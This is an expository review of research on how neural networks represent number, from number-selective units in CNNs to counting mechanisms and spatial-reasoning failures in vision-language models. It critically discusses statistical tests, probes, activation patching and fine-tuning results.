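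Other neurons have no preferred number. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, found monkey neurons whose responses steadily rose or fell as the number of dots increased from 2 to 32. These neurons also carry information about number, but a search for tuned units could miss them.

### Why dot arrays need controls

If all dots are the same size, 30 dots cover 30 times the area of one, so a unit that measures total area will seem to respond to number. Keeping the total area constant removes this cue but creates another, because the dots must then shrink as their number grows. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, therefore used several sets of images. The approximate areas in two of them, in pixels, follow from the dots' average radius of 7 pixels in the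 standard set and the fixed total in the other:

| Image set | Total area, 1 dot | Total area, 30 dots | Area per dot, 1 dot | Area per dot, 30 dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 150 | 4,600 | 150 | 150 |
| Constant total area | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 40 |

The constant-area set also kept the average distance between dots nearly the same. A third set used circles, rectangles, ellipses and triangles, and kept the outline around the whole group constant for numbers above four. A unit that responds to number alone should behave the same way in all three sets.

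Even when the total area of the dots is fixed, other cues still vary with their number. For example, the total perimeter of *N* equal circles with combined area *A* is 2√(πAN), which grows with *N*. In *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019), Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues trained 144 networks on unlabelled dot images, then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal vectors to pick the image with more dots. After one pass through the training images, the choices followed total perimeter more closely than number. After 200 passes, they followed number most closely. People also relied mainly on number, but only 5 of 40 showed no bias from the dots' size or spacing.

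### Number units in an object-recognition network

Nasr and colleagues trained a convolutional network on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The network named the main object correctly in 49.9% of new photographs and never received labels for number. They then showed it 336 dot images, seven for each of 16 numbers between 1 and 30 in each of the three image sets.

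To select number units, they used a two-way analysis of variance, which splits a unit's response *y* to an image with number *n* from set *s* into

y = μ + αₙ + βₛ + γₙₛ + ε

Here μ is the unit's average response, αₙ the effect of number, βₛ the effect of the image set, γₙₛ their interaction and ε the remaining variation between images. A unit counted as selective if the effect of number was significant at *p* < 0.01 and the other two effects were not. Of the 37,632 units in the final convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion.

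The selected units resembled number neurons. Most preferred small numbers, with 1,110 preferring one dot and only 24 preferring 20. Their tuning curves widened with the preferred number but had a nearly constant width on a logarithmic scale.

To connect the units to behaviour, Nasr and colleagues fed their responses into a small second network and trained it to judge whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Like people and animals, it made more errors when the numbers were close together or large. On trials the network got wrong, the units' average response to their preferred number was 91% as strong as on correct trials.

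This is evidence that number can be decoded from the selected units, but not that the original network uses it. The original network outputs only object categories, and the second network learned to use the units by training on examples labelled for number. A follow-up, *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (Nasr and Nieder, 2021), has the same limit. Removing units that preferred empty images specifically impaired judgements of zero, which shows that those judgements depended on the units, but not that object recognition did.

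### Number units without training

In 2021, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues reported similar units in untrained networks. In an earlier version of the work, *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues shuffled the weights within each convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early object-recognition network, and then showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots, again in three sets. The published study used random initial weights. Its number units supported comparisons of two numbers, even when total area or dot size was misleading, according to KAIST Breakthroughs' *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (2021).

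Kim and colleagues traced the tuning to earlier units whose responses only rise or only fall with number. A small example shows how these could produce a peak. Suppose one unit's response is A = max(0, log₂ n − 2), which is positive only above four dots, and another's is B = max(0, 2 − log₂ n), which is positive only below four. If both inhibit a third unit, its response might be

max(0, 2 − A − B)

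The third unit's response is 2 for four dots, 1 for two or eight, and 0 for one or sixteen, so the unit is tuned to four and its curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. With enough random connections, some units should receive suitable combinations of inputs by chance.

Nasr and colleagues found that removing the rising and falling units from their network hardly changed the tuned ones. This result seems to contradict the explanation above, but they removed only units that had passed the selection test. A unit whose response rises with number but also depends on dot size would have failed the test and stayed in the network, where it could still contribute to the tuning.

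### The flaw in the selection test

Zhang and Wu argue in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that Nasr and colleagues found number-selective units because they tested too few images. A unit counts as selective only if the image set has no significant effect on its response. With a small sample, a unit can easily meet this criterion because a real effect can go undetected.

Suppose a unit's average response differs between two image sets by 0.2 standard deviations of its responses to individual images. With *k* images for each number and set, each average covers 16*k* images, so the expected test statistic is

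z = 0.2 / √(2/16k)

It has to exceed about 2.58 for the difference to be significant at *p* < 0.01. The table shows this imaginary unit alongside the share of selective units in the object-recognition network as Zhang and Wu increased the number of images.

| Images per number and set | Expected z | Chance of missing the difference (%) | Selective units in the network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.5 | 86 | 9.6 |
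| 20 | 2.5 | 52 | about 2 |
| 80 | 5.1 | under 1 | 0 |

If the 37,632 units had no relation to number, only about 1% of them, or 376, should show a significant effect of number by chance. Undetected effects of the image set explain the 3,601 selective units better than the point Zhang and Wu emphasise, that 336 images are few compared with the number of units. Most of the selective units probably did respond to number, but also to properties such as dot size.

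With the original sample size, 12.8% of the units in an untrained network also passed the test, and their share fell in the same way as the sample grew. Zhang and Wu take these units as proof that the test is unsound, while Kim and colleagues see such units as a possible origin of the number sense in newborn animals. The percentages alone don't show which interpretation is right.

Results from the larger samples don't rule out tuning, either. With enough images, the test rejects a unit for even a tiny effect of dot size, although number may account for nearly all of the unit's response. Comparing effect sizes, such as the share of variation each factor explains, would be more informative than testing whether each effect is significant.

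A related problem affects the search for number-tuned neurons in animals. *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?* (2013) simulated neurons whose responses only rise or fall with number, added noise, and analysed them the same way as recordings from monkeys. With noise, such a neuron can respond most, on average, to a number in the middle of the range and so appear tuned to it. The review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* concludes that such neurons could explain the recordings from monkeys that had not been trained on number.

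### Decoding number without selective units

Zhang and Wu also trained a network with the same architecture to name the number of dots. On new images of the same kind, it was 95.6% accurate, and 68.4% of its units were selective. About 60% of units were still selective when the test used 100 images per number and set, so units can pass the test even with a large sample.

They then increased the variation in dot size by 50%. Accuracy fell to 64.2%, although it stayed high for one, two and four dots. With 100 images per combination, no selective units remained. But guessing among 16 numbers would give an accuracy of only 6.25%, so the network could still extract a good deal of information about number even when none of its units passed the selectivity test.

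New shapes cause similar problems. Wu, Zhang and Shu (2018), in *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity*, trained a network to recognise one to six white circles on black. It was 76% accurate on squares, 45% on triangles, and 42% on black circles on white. It tended to overestimate the number of squares, and the number of triangles even more. A square's perimeter is 13% longer than that of a circle with the same area, and an equilateral triangle's is 29% longer, so the network may have relied partly on total edge length.

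Dot images may also be an unfair test for a network trained on photographs. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, therefore trained and tested networks on rendered everyday objects, such as bottles and donuts. They used 16,000 test images and applied a similar selection test:

| Training task | Selective units in the final layer (%) |
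|---|---|
| Objects | 0.39 |
| Number | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.19 |

The network trained only on number had the fewest selective units, and these responded most strongly to 28 or 30 objects. It still classified number well, with an F1 score of 0.64 out of 1 on objects like those in training, and it generalised to new objects with lower accuracy. Brandes and colleagues suggest that number is spread across many units. This fits the results, but their large sample makes the selection test very strict, so some units that failed it could still be approximately tuned to number.

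Brandes and colleagues found little information about number in the object-trained network. But in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024) could decode number from object-trained networks across photorealistic scenes. Brandes and colleagues attribute the difference partly to Chapalain and colleagues' easier task, which used 6 widely spaced numbers instead of 16 closely spaced ones. Leaving out the supposedly selective units even improved the decoding. By contrast, *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* (2026) reports that, among neurons active while monkeys planned one to five hand movements, selective neurons predicted the planned number much better than unselective ones.

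### Learning number from actions

Networks can also learn about number without number labels or language. In *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*, Kondapaneni and Perona (2021) trained a network on pairs of images showing up to three squares before and after an action. The network had to tell whether someone had added a square, removed one, or only shaken the squares into new positions. In one version, the squares varied in size and contrast, so overall brightness was a poor guide to their number.

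The network's image vectors lay along a line, ordered by the number of objects in each image. This order held for up to 30 objects, although the training images contained at most three. Images with few objects formed a separate cluster for each number, while those with more objects merged. An image's position along the line could therefore be used to identify small numbers exactly and estimate larger ones roughly. But the network became worse at identifying the action when there were more than three objects, so the number estimates generalised better than the task it was trained on.

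Adding, removing and shaking change the number of objects by +1, −1 and 0, so the task is related to number, although Kondapaneni and Perona describe it as unrelated. The result shows that a network can learn an ordered scale from changes in number without being told the totals. This is a weaker claim than saying that a network can learn number from an unrelated task.

### Vision transformers and VLM encoders

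Most of these studies used convolutional networks. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared trained and untrained versions of 12 networks, including vision transformers and the image encoder of UniCL, a vision-language model. The results suggest that training matters more for separating number from other quantities than for detecting it.

In AlexNet, 7.7% of units were number-selective before the network was trained on photographs, and 5.7% were afterward. A linear classifier picked the image with more dots 84.5% of the time using the untrained network's responses and 85.4% using the trained network's. The difference was larger when the classifier had to pick the image with the higher proportion of white dots and that image had fewer white dots in total. Accuracy was then 49.9%, about chance, with the untrained network and 60.6% with the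 trained one.

Cho and colleagues then measured the angle between the directions that encode number and proportion. If the angle is θ, removing all variation along the proportion direction leaves sin θ of the number direction's length, which is all of it at 90° and half at 30°. Training increased the angle in all 12 networks and reduced the overlap between responses to different combinations of number and proportion.

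When the researchers artificially increased the angle, removing one quantity did less damage to a decoder for the other. Yet new decoders trained on the altered responses were about as accurate as before. Number can therefore be equally easy to decode from two networks that differ in how well they separate it from proportion. The researchers trained these decoders themselves, so the experiment does not show that any of the networks uses number.

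*NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether complete VLMs represent number, using images of 1 to 100 objects. Linear probes could identify the number from early layers of the vision encoder. But the probes' training images used dots of constant size, so the total coloured area was proportional to the number of dots. A probe on the average patch vector could have measured coloured area instead of number, which is the confound that the dot-array controls are meant to prevent.

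The models' answers are better evidence that they don't simply measure area. When Fu and colleagues kept the total area of the objects constant, average accuracy rose from 77.8% to 79.1% in the four better models and from 20.2% to 32.2% in the three weaker ones. Models that judged number by total area should have done worse. The seven models could still have used the size of each object, which shrank in these images as the number grew.

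## How vision-language models count

To count the dots in a picture, a system has to separate them from one another, include each one exactly once, keep a running total and put it into words. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which step failed. A model that answers "six" for seven dots may have treated two neighbouring dots as one, skipped a dot, lost one while adding, or reached seven but written the wrong number.

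A VLM that answers immediately has to accumulate the total inside its layers. One way is to estimate all the dots in parallel. Suppose the final token attends equally to all *N* image tokens, and *n* of them contain a dot, which adds a vector *v* to the token. The final token then receives

(1/N) · nv = (n/N) v

In a picture with 144 image tokens, going from three dots to four strengthens this signal by a third, while going from nine to ten strengthens it by only a ninth. Larger numbers are therefore harder to tell apart if noise grows with the signal. The background also matters because, if the final token attended only to the dots, it would receive (1/n) · nv = v for any number of dots.

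The other way to count is to keep a running total. Each token in the language model can read earlier tokens, so the second dot's token could read "one" from the first and store "two", the third could read "two" and store "three", and so on. Each total depends on the previous one, which must be computed in an earlier layer, so the number of layers limits how far the model can count this way.

### Errors by number

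In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on images of one to ten items. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last column, answers off by one also count as correct.

| Model | Black dots | Coloured polygons | Realistic objects | Black dots, within one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 | 54 | 73 | 96 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73 | 70 | 89 | 95 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 24 | 33 | 54 | 39 |

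Each dot sits in its own cell of 28 by 28 pixels, the area that one image token covers in Qwen2.5-VL. This makes the dots easy for the model to separate, so its errors probably come mostly from later steps.

Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell to 35% for 11 to 20 dots and 10% for 21 to 30. Its answers were within one of the correct count 80% of the time in the first range and 32% in the second. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline on coloured backgrounds. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average error was 4% of the true number for fewer than ten objects and 45% for 40 to 50. The average error across four models ranged from 36 to 80% for cross-hatched objects, compared with 7 to 10% for plain green ones, perhaps because the hatching obscures the objects' edges.

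### Where the number moves

Che and colleagues traced the number through Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a form of activation patching called Visual Activation Patching. They made 100 pairs of dot images with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five. They patched groups of tokens between the images in each pair, one layer at a time, and recorded how often the answer switched to the other number.

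Up to layer 14 of 28, replacing all the image tokens usually switched the answer. From layer 15 this effect dropped sharply, and replacing the last prompt token began to switch the answer instead, with the strongest effect at layer 23. Replacing the words of the question had almost no effect, so the count seems to pass directly from the image tokens to the last prompt token, as Salazar and colleagues found for recognising objects. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B showed the same shift. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing the image tokens also stopped working, but replacing the last prompt token did not become effective.

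This shows where the model transfers the number, but not where it adds up the dots. Replacing all the image tokens of a three-dot image brings in two more dots, so the answer would change whether the tokens contained a total or only separate dots.

### Four kinds of attention head

To find the heads involved, Che and colleagues patched one head at a time and measured how far the scores of the two numbers shifted. By their threshold, 43 of the 784 heads mattered. They then used a second method, HeadLens, to translate each head's output into words. An attention layer's output is a sum over its heads,

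x̂ = Σᵢ hᵢWᵢ

where *h*ᵢ is the output of head *i* and *W*ᵢ is that head's part of the output matrix. HeadLens takes a single term and computes a score for every word in the vocabulary:

ℓᵢ = U T(hᵢWᵢ) + c

Here *U* and *c* are the model's own final output map, and *T* is a learned map that adjusts for the difference between this layer and the last one. Che and colleagues trained *T* on the combined output of all heads in a layer, so that it would not force each head to resemble the final answer. From the decoded words and the attention patterns, they describe four kinds of head:

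| Kind | Location | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | Mostly layer 1 | Attend to objects; decoded words include colours and shapes |
| Cross-modal routing | Mostly layers 18–24 | Attend to the image and affect the answer; some decode to numbers |
| Counting aggregation | Late layers, especially 26 | Attend little to the image; often decode to the right number |
| Awareness | One head each in layers 23 and 26 | Decode to "1" if any object is present, or to words such as "unnecessary" and "impossible" |

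These labels go somewhat beyond the evidence. The most important head, in layer 26, gives only 3% of its attention to the image, and the top word decoded from it is the right number 55% of the time. But the last prompt token already encodes the number by layer 23, so this head may strengthen an existing answer instead of adding anything up. One of the routing heads, in layer 18, has a large effect and gives 94% of its attention to the image, but its top word is the right number only 3% of the time. If it translates dots into a number, HeadLens does not detect this. About 13% of its image attention falls on the dots, which is more than their share of the area. The rest goes to the background, which a parallel estimate would also need. The "difficulty" label depends on the words decoded from a single head.

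Che and colleagues also disabled heads by replacing each one's output with its average. For each of several tasks, they listed the 20 heads whose loss most reduced the correct answer's score. The lists for counting and for reasoning-heavy tasks shared about ten heads, over a third of all the heads on either list. Counting shared few heads with naming colours. The researchers measured answer scores, not accuracy, so it is unclear how many of these heads the model can lose before it miscounts.

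### What training on counting improved

The intervention in *Counting Circuits* has three parts. Che and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 8,000 images of dots and polygons. They added a loss that pulled attention towards the objects in layers with many grounding or routing heads, and they sharpened the attention of the important heads. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy in percent as they added each part. The last column averages three tests of general visual reasoning, including mathematics.

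| Training | Realistic objects | PixMo-Count photographs | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.8 | 61.7 | 59.1 |
| With attention loss | 82.3 | 63.3 | 59.5 |
| With sharpened heads | 84.8 | 64.2 | 59.6 |

The headline gain of 8.36 points is the average over the two counting sets. Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for more than half of it, and for two thirds of the 1.5-point gain on general tests. The parts that depend on the analysis of attention heads add less. The attention loss adds 2.6 points on the realistic set, which is about five more correct answers because the set has only 180 images.

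After training on up to ten dots, Qwen3-VL-8B also counted larger numbers more accurately, rising from 35% to 48% on 11 to 20 dots and from 10% to 18% on 21 to 30. As a control for the general tests, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name colours and shapes, which lowered its average score on them by 0.3 points, so training on simple images isn't enough to produce the benefit. But each control image contained only one object, so the benefit might come from practice with several objects at once rather than from counting itself.

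### Readable counts and influential tokens

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what a probe can read from a token with how the token affects the model's output. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to classify images by the number of objects, from one to ten. The objects were black squares covering one patch and black rectangles covering three. The network made no errors on test images, so it must have learned to count a rectangle's three patches as one object.

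The network's answer comes from a summary token, as in many image classifiers. Huang and Chang trained linear probes on this token and on randomly chosen object tokens, then patched the same kinds of token between images with different numbers of objects:

| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy | Effect of patching on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Low but rising | Changes it |
| Object | Final | Over 90% | None |
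| Summary | Middle | Over 90% | None |
| Summary | Final | Over 90% | Changes it |

An object token can affect the answer only if the summary token reads from it in a later layer. In the final layers, the summary token seems to have stopped reading from the object tokens, so their count doesn't affect the answer even though it is accurate. Patching the summary token's own count in the middle layers also has no effect, probably because later layers keep adding information from the object tokens, which still reflect the original image, and this outweighs the patched count.

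Conversely, a token can change the answer even though the probe reads little from it. Given an image of a single rectangle, the network answered "one". Huang and Chang replaced the rectangle's vectors with those of the same rectangle in an image that also contained two squares. The answer rose to "two" at layers 7 and 8, counting from 0, but never reached "three". With vectors from a four-object image, the rectangle alone again gave "two", and the rectangle with one of the squares gave "three" at layers 6 and 7. Adding a second square never gave "four".

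The object tokens seem to contain partial counts that later layers combine. A single token can therefore raise the total without containing enough information for a probe to predict it. Huang and Chang's probe used only one object token at a time, so a probe that combined all of them might have predicted the total much better.

### Running totals and parallel estimates

In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) looked for running totals in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used a tool called CountScope to copy an object's vectors onto a placeholder in a simple test image, then asked the model how many objects there were. Unlike a probe, this method reveals a number that the model itself can use.

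In images of five identical objects, the first object gave "one" with an average probability of 0.51, the second "two" with 0.63, the third "three" with 0.71 and the fifth "five" with 0.76. The fourth was more likely to give "five" (0.49) than "four" (0.34). The pattern was much clearer in text lists of a repeated word, where each word up to the ninth gave its own position with a probability of at least 0.84.

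A further test checked whether the model continues from such a number. Suppose one image has five objects and another has four. Hasani and colleagues copied the vectors of the last two objects in the first image onto the first two in the second. If the model keeps a running total, it should continue from five through the two remaining objects and answer

5 + 4 − 2 = 7

The effect was scored by how much the probability of the predicted answer rose and that of the original answer fell, so a complete switch from the original answer to the predicted one would score 1. With two copied objects, the score was 0.42 for images and up to 0.90 for text. Running totals therefore affect the model's answers about images, but other information does too.

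Part of that other information may be an estimate of the total made in parallel. If the model only kept a running total, the last object should always be the best source for the answer, but in images nearby objects often carried the total as well. In images of 10 by 10 patches, the background tokens gave the correct total with a probability of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for the object tokens. The vision encoder could have spread an estimate across the whole picture, because its patches can all attend to one another. The background result alone does not show this, since background tokens after the last object could also copy a finished running total.

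Another experiment fits both accounts. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small VLM to count black stones on Go boards. When they masked the tokens of one to five stones, the model's answer fell by exactly the number masked. Both a sum over all the stones and a running total that skipped the masked ones would fall this way.

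VLMs most plausibly combine the two, with the encoder supplying a rough estimate and the language model adding a noisy running total in reading order. The model seems to answer with the largest total anywhere in the image. When Hasani and colleagues replaced the last object's vectors with those of the last object in an image with fewer objects, the answer tended to fall by only one, to the largest total that remained.

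Running totals also help explain why models struggle to count many objects. CountScope could read "one" from about layer 5 but "nine" only from about layer 16, as expected if each total depends on the one before it. Dividing the image should help, because the model can start a new count in each part. When lines split the image into four regions, accuracy on 10 to 20 objects rose from 10.0% to 50.4%, and CountScope found the correct number for each region more often. A preference for multiples of four may account for part of the gain, as in Izadi and colleagues' similar test.

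Written reasoning could in principle let a model keep a running total over as many steps as necessary. In the undivided images, written reasoning raised accuracy only to 15.3%. Sengupta and colleagues tested a Qwen3 reasoning model that gave no usable number for 635 of 720 images with ten or more objects on coloured backgrounds, often because it never stopped reasoning.

### Redirecting attention

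If models miscount because they overlook objects, directing their attention to the objects should improve their counts. Sengupta and colleagues tried 18 ways of changing the attention weights in Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL-A3B. Some changed attention to the whole image, while others used a segmentation model to find the objects first. The table shows a selection of these, with error as a percentage of the true count and accuracy in percent.

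| Change to attention | Qwen: error, drawn images | Qwen: accuracy, drawn images | Qwen: accuracy, photographs | Kimi: error, drawn images | Kimi: accuracy, drawn images | Kimi: accuracy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 33 | 22 | 14 | 32 | 16 |
| Whole image doubled, all layers | 25 | 7 | 23 | 35 | 16 | 20 |
| Whole image halved, all layers | 16 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 20 | 14 |
| Objects doubled, early layers | 8 | 35 | 22 | 15 | 29 | 18 |
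| Objects doubled, middle layers | 27 | 11 | 22 | 22 | 24 | 16 |
| Objects doubled and background halved, late layers | 7 | 35 | 26 | 16 | 30 | 14 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that strengthening attention to the objects in early or late layers is the most reliable method. But the gains are small, and the late-layer version lowered Kimi's accuracy on both kinds of image. Judging by the reported accuracies, the photograph test seems to have used about 50 images, so Qwen's rise from 22% to 26% would be two more correct answers. With 18 methods, two models and two sets of images, some improvements of this size should occur by chance.

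The largest effects were harmful. Doubling attention to the objects in the middle layers, which include those where the number moves to the last prompt token, cut Qwen's accuracy on drawn images from 33% to 11%. The drop makes it unlikely that the model simply attends too little to the objects. It would be explained if the model estimates the number in parallel, partly from the share of attention that falls on objects, because doubling the attention weights on them would then change the estimate. The attention loss in *Counting Circuits* may have worked better because the model could adapt to the new weights during training.

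### From a total to a number word

Pang and colleagues argue that models fail mainly at the last step, when they have to name the total. Their small VLM learned to count up to 99 characters in text but only up to 49 stones in images. Its accuracy was perfect within these ranges but zero for 50 or more stones, where it often answered "49". It could still judge whether an image and a text contained the same number of items, with over 70% accuracy (chance is 50%) for a range of counts above 49.

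So the model retained some information about quantities too large for it to output correctly, though not necessarily an exact total. Pang and colleagues also trained a probe that correctly detected each stone on boards with up to 120 stones. This shows that the model represents the stones separately, but not that it represents their total, because the researchers added up the detections themselves.

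Errors made by Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model, suggest that it counts differently in images and text. When it miscounted characters in text, it was often off by exactly one, as if it had followed a procedure with a small fault. Its errors on Go boards were scattered widely, which looks more like estimation. In the small VLM, the attention heads needed for counting in images and in text did not overlap at all in 74% of examples. However, Hasani and colleagues found similar running totals in both, so the two kinds of counting are probably not entirely separate in larger models.

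In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) raised InternVL2-1B's accuracy on one set of shapes from about 27% to 46% by steering its activations towards the correct number. They had to know that number to choose the steering direction, so the gain shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that the model already had the right total.

### When the usual number replaces the visible one

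A model can also skip counting. If it recognises a dog, it can answer that the dog has four legs without examining them. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested this with altered pictures of familiar things, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes, on five models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

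| What the models had to count | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Legs of animals with an extra leg | 2.1 |
| Rows or columns of altered game boards | 2.3 |
| Parts of altered car and shoe logos | 6.1 |
| Stars or stripes of altered flags | 9.3 |
| Marks in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.4 |
| Pieces on altered chessboards | 26.3 |

The overall average of 17% covers six counting tasks, on which the models averaged 11%, and a set of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which they scored about 51%, close to chance. On the animal task, 94% of answers gave the animal's usual number of legs.

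All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. This confirms that they knew the usual numbers, but not that they could count the parts, since they could have given the same answers without counting. A fifth leg may also be hard to distinguish from the other four. However, a linear probe on open models' vision encoders was 95% accurate on the leg-counting pictures, which makes poor vision a less likely cause of the errors.

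Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of answers that matched the usual number from 76% to 35%. Vo and colleagues take this as evidence that the background prompts the model to recall a familiar answer. But for some pictures, the procedure also cropped the image or substantially changed the object's appearance, which could have made the parts easier to see. Adding the subject's name, such as "Adidas", to the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. This is more direct evidence of recall, because the name adds no information about the number of stripes.

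Telling the models to rely only on the image and showing them examples of animals with extra legs both helped very little. Training in explicit counting seems to help more. Molmo-72B, which learned to point to objects as it counts, and Moondream-2B averaged 36% and gave the usual number less than half as often as the five larger commercial models.

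## Where spatial and count information is lost

Suppose a picture shows a red square to the left of a blue circle, and a VLM answers that the square is on the right. The correct information could have gone missing at any of four points, and a different result would identify each:

| Point of loss | Result that would identify it |
|---|---|
| The vision encoder never represents the fact | Even a flexible probe on all the patch vectors, with plenty of training data, fails to find it |
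| The projector removes it | A probe finds it in the encoder's output but not in the image tokens |
| The language model doesn't carry it to the answer position | A probe finds it in the image tokens but not at the final prompt token, and inserting it there corrects the answer |
| It arrives, but the model doesn't use it | A probe finds it at the final token, and reversing it there leaves the answer unchanged |

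A failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing, because the probe may be unsuited to the task. Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, trained probes on encoder vectors for BLINK, a benchmark of photographs with questions such as whether a car is beneath a cat. The probes scored 48 to 62%, while complete VLMs scored 69 to 89%. Gazak and colleagues infer that the VLMs rely partly on learned information about familiar objects. But a probe that receives only the image also has no information about which objects the question names.

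A successful probe can mislead too, so researchers also have to intervene to tell whether information failed to arrive or arrived unused.

### Sophon: the same question without objects

Gazak and colleagues' benchmark is also called Sophon. Each picture shows 30 to 60 blue points on a grey background with grid lines, and a red copy of them that is shifted, rotated or scaled. The points lie on a line, a Cartesian grid or a polar grid. The model's task is to determine whether the two sets line up, which way the red points should move to match the blue ones, which of two pictures shows the better match, or how large the rotation or scaling is.

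| Model | Sophon (%) | BLINK, spatial questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.6 | 88.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.4 | 86.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 81.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, compressed | 54.7 | 81.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 52.1 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.1 | 88.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 49.8 | 82.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 47.7 | 68.5 |

Thirty untrained people scored 84% to 94% on seven of the eight kinds of question with fixed answers, and 71% on the eighth. The open models' averages are close to chance, but this doesn't mean they guess every time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy ranges from 0 to 94% depending on the task, and it answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about the direction of rotation.

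Gazak and colleagues then looked for the direction of the change at each stage. Linear probes on five vision encoders identified the direction with 83 to 85% accuracy. They were nearly perfect for shifts and scaling (97 to 100%) but much weaker for rotation (57 to 78%). In the language models of four open VLMs, a probe at the final prompt token distinguished left from right with 80 to 86% accuracy at every depth tested, including the last layer. Removing the list of possible answers from the prompt changed the accuracy by less than 3 percentage points. The projector therefore preserves information about left and right.

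The researchers used the logit lens, which applies a model's own final output map to vectors from earlier layers. At every layer, the models ranked the correct word above its opposite 48 to 51% of the time, which is about chance. When the final answer was wrong, the correct word typically ranked second in the whole vocabulary. Because the prompt contained both words, this shows only that the models favored the two options over other words.

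As a further control, Gazak and colleagues gave the models the points' coordinates as text. LLaVA-NeXT then correctly named the direction of a shift along a line 85% of the time, up from 41%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly judged whether rotated sets line up 95.8% of the time, up from 56%. They conclude that each part of the model works, and that the failure is in routing the spatial signal to the answer.

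The text version is an easier task, though, because it provides a pairing of points that the picture lacks. It lists each set's points in order of position, so on a line the first red point is always the copy of the first blue one, and comparing their coordinates gives the answer.

### Has the answer arrived, or only its ingredients?

The probes also leave open whether the models ever work out the direction of the shift. Suppose the vector at the final token contains the average horizontal position of the red points, x_r, along a direction *u*, and that of the blue points, x_b, along a perpendicular direction *v*, both of length 1:

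h = x_r u + x_b v

A probe with the weights u − v then gives

(u − v) · h = x_r − x_b

The sign of this difference shows whether the red points lie to the right or left of the blue ones. But the probe performs the subtraction, and the model may contain the information needed for the answer without ever doing so itself.

The weak results for rotation fit this possibility. If a rotation about the centre moves a point from (x_b, y_b) to (x_r, y_r), its direction depends on the sign of

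x_b y_r − y_b x_r

A linear probe can subtract one position from another but can't multiply them, so it should do well on shifts and badly on rotations unless the network has already compared the two sets. The loss of rotation information may therefore begin in the encoder, despite the average of 83 to 85%.

Repeating the probe after removing the separate red and blue positions from the vectors would help settle the question. If the probe could still read the direction, the model must have computed it.

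### Where training repairs the failure

Gazak and colleagues fine-tuned the four open VLMs on 1,000 Sophon examples, changing only selected parts of each model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix *W* fixed and adds the product of two narrow trainable matrices:

W′ = W + 2BA

Here *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows. The table gives percent accuracy on a test with the same number of examples for each direction.

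| Part trained | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Idefics3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| Projector | 49.1 | 43.0 | 51.9 |
| Last layers of the encoder and language model | 47.6 | 56.2 | – |
| Language model except its last five layers | 82.5 | 70.8 | 86.1 |

Training only the encoder left accuracy unchanged in three of the four models. In models trained throughout, undoing the changes to the early and middle language layers returned accuracy to 52–55%, while undoing those to the last five layers or to the encoder changed it by at most 1.4 points. The improvement therefore lies in the early and middle language layers. The last five layers must already work well enough, because they turned the improved signal into correct answers without any training of their own.

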